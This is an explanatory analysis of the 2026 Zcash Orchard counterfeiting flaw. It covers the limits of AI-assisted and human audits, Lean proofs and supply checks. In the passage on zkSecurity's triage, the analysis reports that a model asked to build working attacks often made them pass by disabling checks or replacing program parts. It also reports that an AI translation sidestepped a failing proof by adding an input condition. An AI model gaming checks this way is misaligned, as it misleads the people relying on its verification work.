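Among 1,000 systems like Zcash, with *p* = 20% and *d* = 25%, 200 would have a serious flaw. The review would catch 50 of them and miss 150. The 800 sound systems would also get a clean result, so 150 of the 950 clean results, or about 16%, would be wrong. If the review caught 90% of flaws, it would miss only 20, and about 2.4% of the 820 clean results would be wrong.

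The table gives the chance of a remaining flaw for other values:

| Chance of a flaw before the review | *d* = 25% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

All of these inputs are illustrative because no detection rate for Mythos on this kind of code is public. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*. If a review catches a quarter of flaws (*d* = 0.25), a clean result lowers the odds by only a quarter.

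The missing scope directly affects *d*. Suppose Mythos catches 90% of the flaws in code it examines, but there is only a 50% chance that Anthropic had it examine the part with the flaw. The detection rate is then 45%, and with *p* = 20% the chance of a remaining flaw is about 12% instead of 2.4%.

Earlier reviews also complicate the choice of *d*. Any flaw still in Zcash in June had survived years of reviews, so it was probably harder to find than an average flaw. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and a review catches 95% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The first review would catch 52.5% of all flaws, but about 95% of those left would be hard, so a second review with the same strengths would catch only about 14% of them. A reviewer with different strengths would do better. How much Mythos added therefore depends partly on how many of the flaws it tends to miss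 are also missed by human experts and Opus 4.8. There is no public data on this overlap.

Zcash's history is a rough guide to *p*. The network had opened three shielded pools by June 2026, and two of them, Sprout and Orchard, had each been found to have a flaw that would have allowed forgery. Three pools are a tiny sample, and developers had repaired both flaws, but a 20% chance of one more does not seem unreasonable. The other bugs found that spring are also evidence against a very low figure. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated*, for instance, describes the repair of a flaw in the handling of Orchard transactions that could crash Zebra. Most of those bugs were in node software, however, so they are better evidence about nodes than about circuits.

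There are decent reasons to think *d* was fairly high. Opus 4.8 had just found a flaw that specialists had missed for four years, and Mythos was Anthropic's stronger line for security work. By June everyone involved knew what kind of mistake to look for, and Hornby, who had found the last one, was helping. Wilcox had also shown he would publish bad news by co-writing a disclosure that halved the price of ZEC. If Mythos had found another serious flaw, he would most likely have kept quiet until engineers had repaired it, so his post is some evidence that no such repair was under way.

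*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) argues that language models perform best on software like that in their training data, such as web browsers and the Linux kernel. It predicts, without measurements, that Mythos used without customization will be weakest on unusual systems, such as custom-built financial software. Zcash's code is also public, so Mythos may well have been trained on it. But few people write zero-knowledge circuits, so the training data will have included far fewer of them than web servers.

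The essay also predicts that an expert in such a field would get much more out of Mythos than the model would achieve alone. Hornby's work with Opus 4.8 looks like an example. If QuillAudits' unsourced figure is right, Opus 4.8 missed the Orchard flaw in three of four broad runs. Who wrote the Mythos prompts, which only Yellow reports, could therefore determine whether the left or right column of the table applies. A value of *d* well above 50% would be reasonable for many runs on the circuit with Hornby's instructions, but 25% might be generous for one general pass over everything called Zcash.

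### Flaws reported after 12 June

Wilcox's claim would be wrong if someone later found a serious protocol flaw that existed in June but was unknown then. CVE-2026-52735, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, is the signature-counting flaw in Zebra that the Foundation repaired on 29 May. It does not disprove the claim, even though OSV published it on 18 August. Entries in the public catalogue can appear months after a repair, so their dates are a poor guide to what Mythos could have missed.

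The Foundation has fixed many other flaws in Zebra since the audit. The Zcash Foundation's *Zebra v6.1.0* lists four fixes from July. One flaw let another node stall Zebra while it was catching up with the ledger, and a second could make a miner build a block too large for the network to accept. The Zcash Foundation's *ZF Engineering Update* (2026) lists three fixes from late September, all involving misbehaving nodes. *Zebra 7.0.0 Release* (Leisten, 2026) lists seven more on 22 October, and the Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 7.1.0* (2026) lists another ten on 16 November.

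The most alarming one came on 25 September. According to the Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 6.4.2 Release* (2026), anyone on the network could crash a Zebra node with a single message, and could do it again after each restart. No funds were at risk. Mythos could not have found this flaw in June because programmers introduced it later, in version 6.4.0, when they moved the code that reads transactions to a shared library and left out a check. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs, found it first.

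Both the protocol and the software have changed since June. Ironwood opened in July. Leisten describes a further upgrade, NU7, planned for about 5 November, which would cut the target time between blocks from 75 seconds to 25, limit the shielded activity in each block and take part of the transaction fees out of circulation. Mythos therefore did not examine the finished version of these rules in June.

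Some of the flaws in the November release may well have been there in June, since the Zcash Foundation doesn't say which versions each one affected. Most of them let another node use up Zebra's memory or stop it from catching up, and the Foundation told ordinary ZEC holders they didn't need to do anything. An operator whose node keeps failing might call these flaws serious, though Wilcox could fairly answer that they are bugs in one program, not in the protocol.

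The Zebra releases contain no clear counterexample, but they are a weak test because they deal mostly with how nodes interact, whereas a counterfeiting flaw would be in a circuit or the proof system. zkSecurity's audit and the later Lean proof address the circuit more directly. The time since Wilcox's post doesn't settle much either, because less than six months have passed and the last such flaw stayed hidden for four years.

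### The price of ZEC

ZEC was trading at about $630 before the disclosure on 4 June. By the next day, it had fallen 52% to about $303, according to The Block. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, announced that he had sold all his ZEC. Exchanges liquidated (forcibly closed) roughly $100 million of traders' positions funded with borrowed money, according to Yellow.

ZEC's price began to recover well before the audit result. On the morning of 8 June, four days before Wilcox's post, it stood at $428.67, up more than 41% from its low, and had regained about 38% of its loss. Over the preceding weekend, ZODL and four other groups had proposed the Ironwood upgrade, and Swihart had explained how the engineers closed the flaw. Either may have encouraged buyers, though prices often rebound after a panic anyway.

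From there, ZEC needed to rise another 47% to get back to $630. Yellow reported after the announcement that the coin had made up much of the fall, but neither Yellow nor Bitcoinist gives a price for 12 or 13 June, so their stories don't show whether the Mythos result moved the market.

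## Earlier reviews that missed the flaw

Before Mythos, outside firms had reviewed two Zcash pools that contained a counterfeiting flaw, but no firm reported it. The value of those reviews depends largely on which parts of the system each firm had agreed to examine.

### The Sprout flaw of 2018

On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company that developed Zcash, was preparing a conference talk when he noticed a small mathematical mistake that could put billions of dollars at risk (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*). The mistake was in BCTV14, the 2014 paper behind the proof system of Sprout, Zcash's first shielded pool.

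That proof system needed public parameters, which participants had generated in a ceremony. OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019) explains that the procedure also produced extra values. A payer who had them could get past a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of another.

The Hacker News (2019) reports that Gabizon immediately told his colleague Sean Bowe, and that the team decided to keep the flaw secret. Only four people knew about it before the repair, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). The company was already preparing the Sapling upgrade, which would use parameters from a new ceremony, so it let Sapling remove the flaw. Meanwhile it withheld the transcript of the old ceremony, presumably because an attacker could have found the extra values there. It claimed that someone had deleted the transcript by accident, but Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted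 unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) quotes its later admission that this was a cover story.

Zcash launched in October 2016, so the flaw was 16 months old when Gabizon found it and two years old when Sapling went live on 28 October 2018. The company told the public on 5 February 2019. The flaw also affected two other cryptocurrencies, Horizen and Komodo, and the company told their developers about it.

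The company said that an attacker could have forged coins without detection, but that it had seen no evidence of this. It believed nobody else had known of the mistake, because expert cryptographers had overlooked it for years. MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company's covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* quotes a statement that finding it took sophistication "that very few people possess".

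Hornby's list of audits for ZecSec shows that NCC Group and Coinspect, another security firm, audited Zcash's first version in 2016. NCC Group's *Zcash Cryptography and Code Review* describes checking the cryptographic implementation for errors and reviewing the source code of Zcash and libsnark, the library that handled Zcash's proofs. But the mistake was in the paper, and the programmers had carried it over into the code, so reviewers who compared the two would have found that they agreed. In Orchard, however, the circuit departed from a correct specification, so a careful comparison could have exposed the flaw.

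Zcash's developers caught one counterfeiting flaw before launch. According to ZecSec's list, the original Zerocash design used a 128-bit hash in its commitments. That is short enough for an attacker to find two different notes with the same commitment.

### What the 2021 and 2022 audits covered

Orchard and its proof system, Halo 2, went live in May 2022 as part of an upgrade called NU5. The Electric Coin Company had hired NCC Group and QEDIT to review the upgrade. The company reported in *NU5 security assessments complete* that neither audit had found a serious or critical issue.

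NCC Group's audit did not cover the faulty multiplication code. *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021) put the Orchard software in scope "with the exception of the 'circuit' part", and its scope list doesn't mention the halo2 repository, where the faulty code was in 2026. If the code was still with the Orchard circuit in 2021, the exception covered it.

An appendix to the report is less clear. It states that all of the Orchard software was in scope and links to a different snapshot of the code, but the only circuit code it names is for a hash function, Poseidon. The reviewers also mention changes in scope and code that was unfinished when they began reviewing the implementation.

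They reported one medium-severity issue and two low-severity ones. The medium issue was in wallet code that accepted addresses the rules forbid. The low ones were a wrong formula in unused code and curve arithmetic whose running time could leak secret numbers. They also reviewed the specification, which did not contain the flaw.

NCC Group addressed its report to eight people working on Zcash, including Hornby and the three engineers who repaired the flaw in 2026. These readers could see that the scope list left out the circuit. The Electric Coin Company's public announcement doesn't mention the omission, so an ordinary ZEC holder would have counted two clean reviews of Orchard, though at most one of them covered the circuit.

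QEDIT's review ran intermittently from 21 April to 24 September 2021 and included the circuit. Its overview lists the Halo 2 proof system, the curve arithmetic and "the actual circuit implementation" among the subjects covered. The circuit multiplies a viewing key by an address's base point, so QEDIT probably read the faulty code and missed the flaw. The only doubt is whether the faulty lines had been written by then. OSV dates the flaw from Orchard's activation, eight months after QEDIT finished, and doesn't give the date when a programmer wrote those lines. Readers can check that date in the code's public history.

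ZecSec also lists a 2022 review in which Mary Maller, a cryptographer, audited Halo 2's design. Halo 2 correctly checked all the equations the circuit gave it, so its design did not cause the flaw. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Query Collision Bug in Halo2* describes a separate bug in the proof system that could make certain unusual circuits unsound, both in Zcash's version of the library and in others. zkSecurity knew of no live circuit that was affected, and developers have since patched the bug.

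Some lists of Zcash's audits are longer. dannywillems, in *Audits and Historical Issues*, a chapter for programmers who work on Orchard, gives four:

- Trail of Bits, a security firm, in 2021, on halo2's proof code and its gadgets, the reusable circuit parts that include the faulty one
- NCC Group in 2021, with the same scope
- Least Authority in 2022, on the Orchard software and its curves
- QEDIT in 2022, on the circuit

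NCC Group's report contradicts the second entry, and QEDIT did its review in 2021. The Trail of Bits audit would matter most, because a second team of experts would have had the faulty file to review, but other records don't support it. Electric Coin Co.'s *A look back NU5 and network sandblasting* credits only QEDIT and NCC Group with NU5's security audits, and ZecSec's list has no Trail of Bits audit of Zcash after 2020. A second list, in dannywillems's *Audits and cross-implementation testing*, gives the Trail of Bits audit a different date and scope.

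Both firms did related work, which may explain the entries. Trail of Bits' *A deep dive into Axiom's Halo2 circuits* (2025) describes two long reviews from 2023 that included elliptic-curve circuits, but these circuits belonged to another company and used a different version of the library. Least Authority's *OrchardZSA Protocol Final Audit Report* covers an extension of Orchard but not the circuit, which it says was reviewed separately.

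After Hornby found the flaw, dgwbirch wrote in *Just Another Bug?* that it had survived at least four rounds of review by leading cryptographers. One way to reach four is to count the reviews by NCC Group, QEDIT and Maller, plus Least Authority's AI-assisted audit of spring 2026. Of these, only QEDIT's and Least Authority's had the faulty code in scope. A review that excludes the circuit cannot detect a flaw in it, so a clean result doesn't change the odds that such a flaw exists.

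### The Lean proof of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, 25 days before Hornby found the flaw, a developer called oxarbitrage published machine-checked proofs about the broken operation, variable-base multiplication, which multiplies a secret number by a point that differs from address to address. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes six collections of proofs, which run from Orchard's elliptic curves up to the parts of its circuit. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a theorem only if every step follows. One theorem states that variable-base multiplication gives the right answer.

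The theorem is true, even though the deployed circuit accepted wrong answers. Both use a multiplication method called double-and-add, which also works with ordinary numbers. To multiply 7 by 6, write 6 in binary as 110 and start with a total of 0. For each digit, from left to right, double the total and add 7 if the digit is 1. The total goes to 7, then 21, then 42.

oxarbitrage wrote a mathematical model of this method by hand and proved that its result always equals ordinary multiplication. In such a model the 7 has a name, and every step that uses the name gets the same 7.

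A circuit is a table of cells that the payer fills in, and two cells must hold the same value only if an equation requires it. In the deployed circuit each step had its own cells for the base, and the missing equation was the one that should have tied them to the 7 from outside. A dishonest payer could write 14 in every step and use the key 3, which is 011 in binary. The total goes to 0, then 14, then 42, and every equation holds. (In the real circuit, only the long middle stage of the calculation had this gap.)

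The post lists fifteen assumptions behind the proofs in a table. One is that Halo 2's mechanism for forcing two cells to be equal works. It did work, but the circuit never applied it to link the base to the address. The table omits the assumption that failed, which was that the handwritten model matches the deployed code. The introduction does say that Lean checks proofs "against an explicit formal model", but the post later calls the multiplication results "circuit-to-specification equivalence theorems", which a reader could easily take as a statement about the live circuit.

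Another theorem, which oxarbitrage calls the formal proof of double-spend prevention, states that if two notes have the same nullifier under the same nullifier key, they have the same commitment. An attacker using the Orchard flaw would have given one note many nullifiers by using a different key each time. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes the key is the same.

oxarbitrage appears to have published no comment on these proofs since the flaw became public.

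Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) had already described a way to avoid the mismatch. A tool called Halva extracts the equations from a Halo2 circuit's own code and loads them into Lean. Nethermind tried the tool on a hash circuit from another project, Scroll, and found a critical bug that would have let someone claim any output for the hash.

QuillAudits argues that an attempt to prove the multiplication theorem from Orchard's real equations would have failed at the cells for the base, because the theorem was false for that circuit. This is right in principle, but the firm doesn't report trying it. It adds that a proof is useful only if the theorem is specified correctly. If the theorem doesn't require the address's own base point, Lean will accept it for the faulty circuit too.

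### Why reading and testing missed it

QuillAudits argues that the auditors missed the flaw because people reading the multiplication code check the algorithm, which was correct. To notice the flaw, they would have had to trace the base back through the circuit's equations and see that the equations didn't connect it to the address.

The way programmers write Halo2 circuits makes this mistake easy. The command assign_advice fills a cell with a value, while copy_advice also adds an equation that ties the cell to an existing one. Honest software puts the right base in the cell with either command, so someone who reads the code as an ordinary program sees the right value in the right place. NCC Group's reviewers studied double-and-add in ordinary code, where that way of reading is enough because the program always uses the value it receives.

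Searching for the wrong command, assign_advice, would not have been enough to identify the flaw either. Circuits often use it legitimately, for new values that other equations determine. BlockSec notes that the corrected code still uses it for the base in every step after the first. The faulty code also had an equation that kept the base constant, and a reviewer could easily have mistaken that for the whole check.

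The middle stage also had a better-known danger, which may have drawn reviewers' attention. To save work, it adds points with a shortcut formula that fails in special cases, such as adding a point to itself. A reviewer would naturally have asked whether a dishonest payer could reach one of those cases. According to OSV, this would require solving the problem on which the curve's security rests, so the reviewer would have been reassured.

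QuillAudits goes further and calls missing equations the kind of bug that human review is least able to catch. It says, without giving a source, that they make up more than 80% of the findings in published audits of zero-knowledge circuits. That figure does little to support the claim, because findings in audit reports are bugs that auditors caught. Nobody knows what share of missing equations reviewers overlook, and few outside reviewers had Orchard's circuit in scope.

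The explanation of why testing failed is better supported. Honest payments never trigger such a flaw, so four years of normal use could not reveal it, however many payments people made.

QuillAudits also dismisses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random inputs. That is fair for fuzzers that generate valid payments, but researchers have also built fuzzers that tamper with the payer's secret values, and these have found many missing equations in other circuits. A crude version would have missed the flaw in Orchard, because changing the base in one step breaks the equation that links it to the next. The tester would have to change the base in every step of the middle stage and recalculate everything that follows. Testing whether the multiplication part could give two different answers for the same key and base would have exposed the flaw, and a programmer could have written that test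 without suspecting a flaw.

### Whether attackers missed it too

In their disclosure of 4 June, Wilcox and colleagues gave several reasons to think nobody had exploited the flaw. The first was that the flaw had "evaded years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers". The Electric Coin Company had made the same argument about Sprout in 2019.

The argument has some force, because each failed search by a capable reviewer is evidence that the flaw was hard to find. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that every serious search of the circuit, by a reviewer or an attacker, has the same chance *d* of finding the flaw, and that before any search all values of *d* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance that *k* searches all miss is the average of (1 − *d*)ᵏ, which is 1/(*k* + 1). If *n* reviews have missed the flaw, the chance that at least one of *m* attackers finds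 it is

1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

| Attackers who search seriously | After 2 missed reviews | After 4 missed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 77% | 67% |

The column for two reviews matches the number of outside audits that had the faulty code in scope, and the column for four matches dgwbirch's count. The two columns differ modestly. The number of attackers matters much more, but nobody knows it. It may well have been zero, since few people understood Halo 2 circuits and several of the best worked on Zcash. The designers also read their own code many times, which should count as some additional review, although authors tend to overlook their own mistakes.

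Attackers also search differently from auditors. An audit firm has a fixed period to review many components and is paid whether or not it finds anything. An attacker could have spent a year on the one circuit that protected the whole pool, and would have had a strong reason to keep any flaw secret. The lack of an earlier report therefore suggests only that no honest researcher had found the flaw.

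The argument was somewhat stronger for Sprout, because an attacker needed the extra values from the ceremony as well as the mathematical insight, and the company withheld the transcript once it knew about the flaw. Orchard's faulty code was public throughout.

Wilcox and colleagues also pointed out that Hornby had been looking for exactly this kind of flaw, that few people are as skilled at finding such flaws, and that he had the newest AI tools, which they said only well-intentioned security researchers could use. This makes it less likely that an attacker with similar tools found the flaw before him in the last days of May. It matters little for the previous four years, when someone could have found the flaw by reading carefully, as Gabizon did with Sprout's.

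## A published audit of the same code by zkSecurity

The security firm zkSecurity began auditing the corrected Orchard circuit for the Tachyon Foundation on Monday 8 June 2026, five days after the circuit went live. Wilcox announced the Mythos result on Friday 12 June. zkSecurity's report, dated 14 July, describes each finding and names the file it is in, which makes it the closest public counterpart to the Mythos audit.

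### What the consultants examined

Two consultants had one week to cover four areas:

- the Action circuit, Orchard's main circuit
- the gadgets it is built from, including those for elliptic curves and hashes
- the part of halo2 that verifies proofs
- the Orchard code outside the circuit, which handles keys, signatures, addresses and unfinished transactions

zkSecurity had a lot to review in one week, so it concentrated on the places where a soundness bug seemed most likely or most dangerous. It warns readers not to take a lack of findings in any area as a guarantee.

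At the client's request, the consultants skipped the halo2 gadgets that Orchard doesn't use, mainly the one for the hash function SHA-256. zkSecurity says this gadget has known, serious soundness flaws. Skipping it makes sense in an audit of Orchard, but a developer who heard only that auditors had found nothing serious in halo2 could use the gadget in another project without knowing about the flaws. The unidentified high-severity issue that Least Authority counted in halo2 may be in this gadget, though this is a guess.

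The consultants audited Orchard 0.14.0 and version 0.5.0 of the halo2 gadgets. NVD's *CVE-2026-54496 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, confirms that both versions contain the fix for Hornby's flaw, so the audit did not test whether the consultants would have found the flaw.

### Four findings

zkSecurity found nothing that affected the security of Orchard as deployed. It listed one medium finding, two low ones and one informational one.

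The medium finding concerns Sinsemilla, a hash function that Orchard uses in its commitments. If a program used the Sinsemilla gadget to hash an empty message, the circuit could accept a wrong answer. Orchard never hashes an empty message, but another project using the library might. zkSecurity's suggested repair would leave Orchard's own equations unchanged. Changing them would require a new verifying key and therefore another hard fork.

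One of the low-severity findings resembles the counterfeiting flaw, but it leaves the multiplier unconstrained instead of the base. It concerns a gadget that multiplies a fixed point by a secret number. A programmer who passes the same secret number to two multiplications might expect the circuit to enforce that both use it. The circuit does not, and in a test zkSecurity got it to accept 5 in one multiplication and 11 in the other. This does no harm in Orchard, which requires only that the payer used some number.

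The other low-severity finding could lose someone money. Zcash software can pass an unfinished payment from one program to another for signing. The signer can check the amount and the recipient, but the library has no tool for checking the encrypted message that the recipient's wallet needs to find the note. A signer could therefore approve a payment that looks right but that the recipient can't see or spend. Nodes don't require the encrypted message to be readable, so zkSecurity doesn't count this as a fault in the protocol.

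The informational finding is that a low-level function accepts a valid proof with extra bytes after it. Other code enforces the correct length, but a program that calls the function directly bypasses that check.

zkSecurity defines medium findings as mostly serious ones that do less damage than high findings or are harder to exploit, and low findings as exploitable only in contrived situations, if at all. The firm therefore found a problem that it would normally call serious. The problem was in code that Zcash uses but had no effect on Zcash.

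zkSecurity used its AI scanner, zkao, during the audit, and it flagged the empty hash and the loose multiplier, the only two findings in the circuit code. The firm doesn't say which model zkao ran on, how often it scanned the code, how many of its alarms were false, or whether the consultants had already noticed the same problems. On the AI part of the work, its report is not much more informative than Wilcox's post.

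### The Lean proof and its limits

zkSecurity considers its most important result to be a first version of a Lean proof covering the whole Action circuit and every gadget it depends on. The proof covers soundness and also completeness, which means that an honest payer can always satisfy the equations.

The firm wrote it with Clean, its own framework for describing circuits in Lean. Mitscha-Baude (2026), in *Clean*, introduces the framework with a circuit that tests whether a number *x* is zero. The output should be 1 if *x* is 0, and 0 otherwise. A standard way to build such a circuit uses two equations and a helper number *h*, which the payer supplies:

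*out* = 1 − *x* × *h*

*x* × *out* = 0

The first equation forces *out* to be 1 if *x* is 0, and the second forces *out* to be 0 otherwise. An honest payer can always satisfy both by setting *h* to 1/*x*, or to 0 when *x* is 0. The soundness theorem is that the output is right for every set of numbers that satisfies the equations. Without the second equation, a payer could choose *x* = 5, *h* = 0 and *out* = 1, so the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any attempted proof.

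The Orchard proof makes the same kind of claim about a far larger circuit. It has no missing steps, and its only assumption is the number of points on Pallas, the elliptic curve that Orchard uses. oxarbitrage had assumed the same number in May because Lean's mathematical library has no method for counting the points on such a curve. Zcash's developers have checked the number with other software, so there is little reason to doubt it.

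The main limit is that no program checked whether the Lean circuit matches Orchard's source code. Halo2 lays out a circuit as a table, while Clean uses a plainer list of equations, so zkSecurity settled for an approximate translation. AI models did much of the translation, under strong instructions to follow the source. The firm admits that it might have accidentally proved a different circuit sound. In the example above, the live code could lack the second equation while the Lean copy has both.

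oxarbitrage's proof had gone wrong in just this way only weeks earlier. zkSecurity at least translated the circuit's equations, whereas oxarbitrage had modelled only the method of multiplication.

The other limit is that people did not write or review all of the specifications, which state what each circuit should do. Suppose the specification of the zero test required only that *out* be 1 when *x* is 0. The first equation alone would satisfy it, and Lean would accept the proof, but a payer could pass off 5 as zero.

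zkSecurity's staff reviewed and helped to write the specification of the Action circuit as a whole, which matters most for Zcash. Errors could remain in the specifications of individual gadgets, in cases that Orchard never uses. A drafting note left in the source text of the published report calls the top-level specification LLM-written and plans a hand-written replacement. The note may simply be older than the review.

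For example, the real hash circuit is unsound for an empty message, so nobody could prove it sound for all messages. The AI-written translation avoided this by requiring every message to have at least one piece. This is like keeping only the second equation of the zero test, which gives the right output for every *x* except 0, and adding the condition that *x* is not 0. The requirement makes the theorem true, and the theorem is still good enough for Orchard. But someone who read only the theorem would not learn that the library accepts empty messages and can get them wrong.

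Despite these limits, zkSecurity believes its process would very probably have exposed any soundness gap in the whole circuit. There is good reason to think so, because if Orchard relied on a missing equation, the final theorem could not be proved and somebody would have to find out why. The empty-message case is a reason for doubt, because the AI met such an obstacle there and removed it by adding a condition on the input. That condition was at least visible. If a model had instead added a missing equation to the Lean copy, a reviewer could have spotted it only by comparing the copy with the source.

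zkSecurity could have tested its belief by translating the old circuit, with its known missing equation, to see whether the proof failed or the AI quietly repaired the circuit. It does not report trying this.

Other teams that use AI to write proofs have the same problem. *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, presents a Lean proof written mostly by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They warn that the Lean statements are not guaranteed to match the paper or any implementation, and they published a guide to help people check the statements against the paper. zkSecurity was already working with the Tachyon Foundation to remove both limits for Orchard. A complete machine-checked proof came later, for Ironwood.

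### From AI alarm to confirmed flaw

zkSecurity has described its use of AI in more detail elsewhere, in a series of posts about other projects. The most useful one here concerns OpenVM, software that runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that zkSecurity first scanned OpenVM around March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. It used a simple prompt, then added instructions maintained by its own experts. It repeated the scans when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out, but the results were no better. Both generations of models made valid observations about the code and confidently rated several of them high or critical, but none of them was exploitable.

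The firm then ran zkao for more than nine and a half hours. It returned many findings, including a critical flaw in a library for pairings, which are calculations on elliptic-curve points that many systems use to check signatures and proofs. The library used a shortcut in which the prover supplies an extra number from a restricted set, but it never checked that the number belonged to the set. A dishonest prover could have made any false pairing equation pass. As in Orchard, the existing equation was correct but a second condition was missing.

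Chaliasos and Pham think the plain scans failed because the parts of OpenVM depend heavily on one another. An AI agent that reads only one folder can miss a flaw that arises only when two sound parts interact. zkao's search also went back and forth between the code and the research literature behind it. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison wasn't controlled. zkSecurity sells zkao, and it doesn't say which model zkao used or how long the plain scans ran. Axiom, which makes OpenVM, is a zkSecurity audit client, and an Axiom co-founder gave feedback on the post.

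Axiom's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* describes Lean proofs that two sets of OpenVM's hash circuits include every necessary equation. Those proofs could not have caught the pairing flaw, which was in different code.

People still had to confirm the flaw that zkao reported. The team didn't have time to study every finding closely, so someone had to pick this one out in a quick review. zkao had supplied a detailed report and a small demonstration, and a brief manual check gave the team enough reason to contact OpenVM's developers. zkSecurity's staff confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaw, worked out which projects it affected and handled the disclosure. OpenVM's maintainers agreed that it was critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0.

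This sifting affects how much you can trust a clean result. If a model flags a flaw 90% of the time, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real alarms, the whole audit's detection rate is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%.

zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports that the firm scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and got over a thousand candidate flaws, and that checking them became its main bottleneck. The firm tried asking a model to turn each of its own reports into a working attack, assuming that an attack that ran would prove the flaw was real. But the model often produced attacks that ran even when the flaw did not exist, for example by disabling checks or replacing parts of the program. Checking these attacks took longer than checking the original reports. Hornby's test avoided this problem by running under Zcash's normal validation rules.

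Nor can reviewers save much time by reading only the findings that the AI rates as severe. zkSecurity's first three posts cover 12 confirmed flaws, in OpenVM, Cloudflare's CIRCL library and Bron Labs's bron-crypto library. The table compares the AI's severity ratings with those of the maintainers:

| Project | Flaws described | AI rated higher | Same rating | AI rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
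| CIRCL | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenVM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bron-crypto | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The AI rated 7 of the 12 flaws higher than the maintainers did. Some of the maintainers' ratings may have been too low, since Cloudflare rates flaws by their effect on its own services and gave a low rating to one that completely broke a proof's soundness. The one flaw the AI underrated is more worrying. It allowed a well-known way of forging signatures, and the AI rated it medium on the assumption that other programs would guard against it.

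zkSecurity has given two rather different accounts of how much it helps to repeat a scan. In February, zkSecurity's *zkao* (2026) called a single scan a coin flip, citing an experiment by the researcher Sean Heelan in which OpenAI's o3 found a known Linux flaw in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate it would take 36 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. By July, Chaliasos, Pham and False Witness Team (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 3*, had concluded that repeated runs of the same model with similar prompts find roughly the same bugs, so that after a few runs there is little to gain.

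Both can be right, since repetition helps only with flaws that a given setup finds some of the time. The plain scans may have been unable to find the OpenVM flaw. Switching models can also change the result, even if it did not on OpenVM. On CIRCL, Opus 4.6 found five of the first six bugs while GPT-5.3 mostly checked its work. In a later scan, GPT-5.4 found more bugs and Opus 4.7 did the checking.

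### What outsiders can check

A programmer can check much of the Orchard report. The audited versions of the code are public, so anyone can open the files the report names, see whether the problems it describes are there, and confirm that Orchard never hashes an empty message. The Lean proofs are also public, and anyone with a suitable computer can recheck them in Lean. A more patient reader could compare the Lean circuit with the source code and look for the kind of mismatch zkSecurity warns about.

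The OpenVM account can be checked similarly, since the code before and after the repair is public and OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) independently lists the affected versions. It scores the flaw 8.7 out of 10, which is high but not critical. The score excludes harm to other systems that rely on the library, where Chaliasos and Pham expect most of the damage.

Readers still have to trust that zkSecurity's consultants carefully read the code in which they found nothing, but with a one-paragraph announcement they have to take everything about an audit on trust. An outsider who suspects that the Mythos audit missed a serious bug can show this only by finding the bug.

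Auditors can have good reasons to publish less, such as when users have not yet patched a flaw. Chaliasos and Pham described the OpenVM flaw on 17 July, five weeks after its public record appeared, when they believed all of OpenVM's partners had upgraded. Least Authority sent its interim reports on Zcash over Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and two of the findings matched private security advisories that the developers were already handling.

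Raw AI output is often not fit to publish. zkSecurity's scans of bron-crypto produced 30 findings, and Bron Labs fixed most of them before zkSecurity had time to validate them. Publishing such a list unchecked would leave the maintainers to separate real flaws from false alarms.

Firms also protect their methods. zkSecurity has put off explaining how zkao searched OpenVM, and Least Authority has shared its toolkit only with selected Zcash developers, though it plans to release it. Chaliasos and colleagues doubt that these methods will stay secret, because AI companies may train later models on the prompts and other researchers will publish similar techniques.

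zkSecurity also notes on its list of public reports that the list is incomplete, without giving a reason. Some clients may prefer to keep an embarrassing report private, so the share of published audits that found serious flaws could be lower than the share of all audits that did.

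## Counting the coins that leave the old pool

An audit of the corrected circuit can show that nobody can forge coins with it now, but not whether anyone forged any in the four years before the emergency repair. Forged coins look like any others inside the pool, so counting coins as they leave is the best hope of finding out.

### Two accounts of the danger

The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* describes two public accounts. On Wednesday 3 June, the Zcash Foundation wrote that the turnstile had confirmed the total supply was intact and that there was no evidence of unauthorised value creation. The next day, Shielded Labs said there was no cryptographic way to determine whether anyone had used the flaw, though it thought this unlikely.

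Both can be true, but the Foundation's account is easy to misread. For each pool, nodes keep a public balance, everything that has entered minus everything that has left, and reject any block that would take it below zero. At the time of the disclosure, Orchard's balance was more than 4 million ZEC. If a forger had already withdrawn 500,000 forged ZEC, the balance would have been 500,000 too low but still far above zero, and nodes would have accepted the withdrawals. This check, called the turnstile, would therefore have "confirmed" the total supply whether or not anyone had used the flaw.

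ZODL also reported that its analysis during the response found no sign of forgery. The public advisory describes one possible method, which is to look for payments in which someone seems to duplicate notes and then merge them. According to OSV, the results are inconclusive because ordinary shielded payments vary so much.

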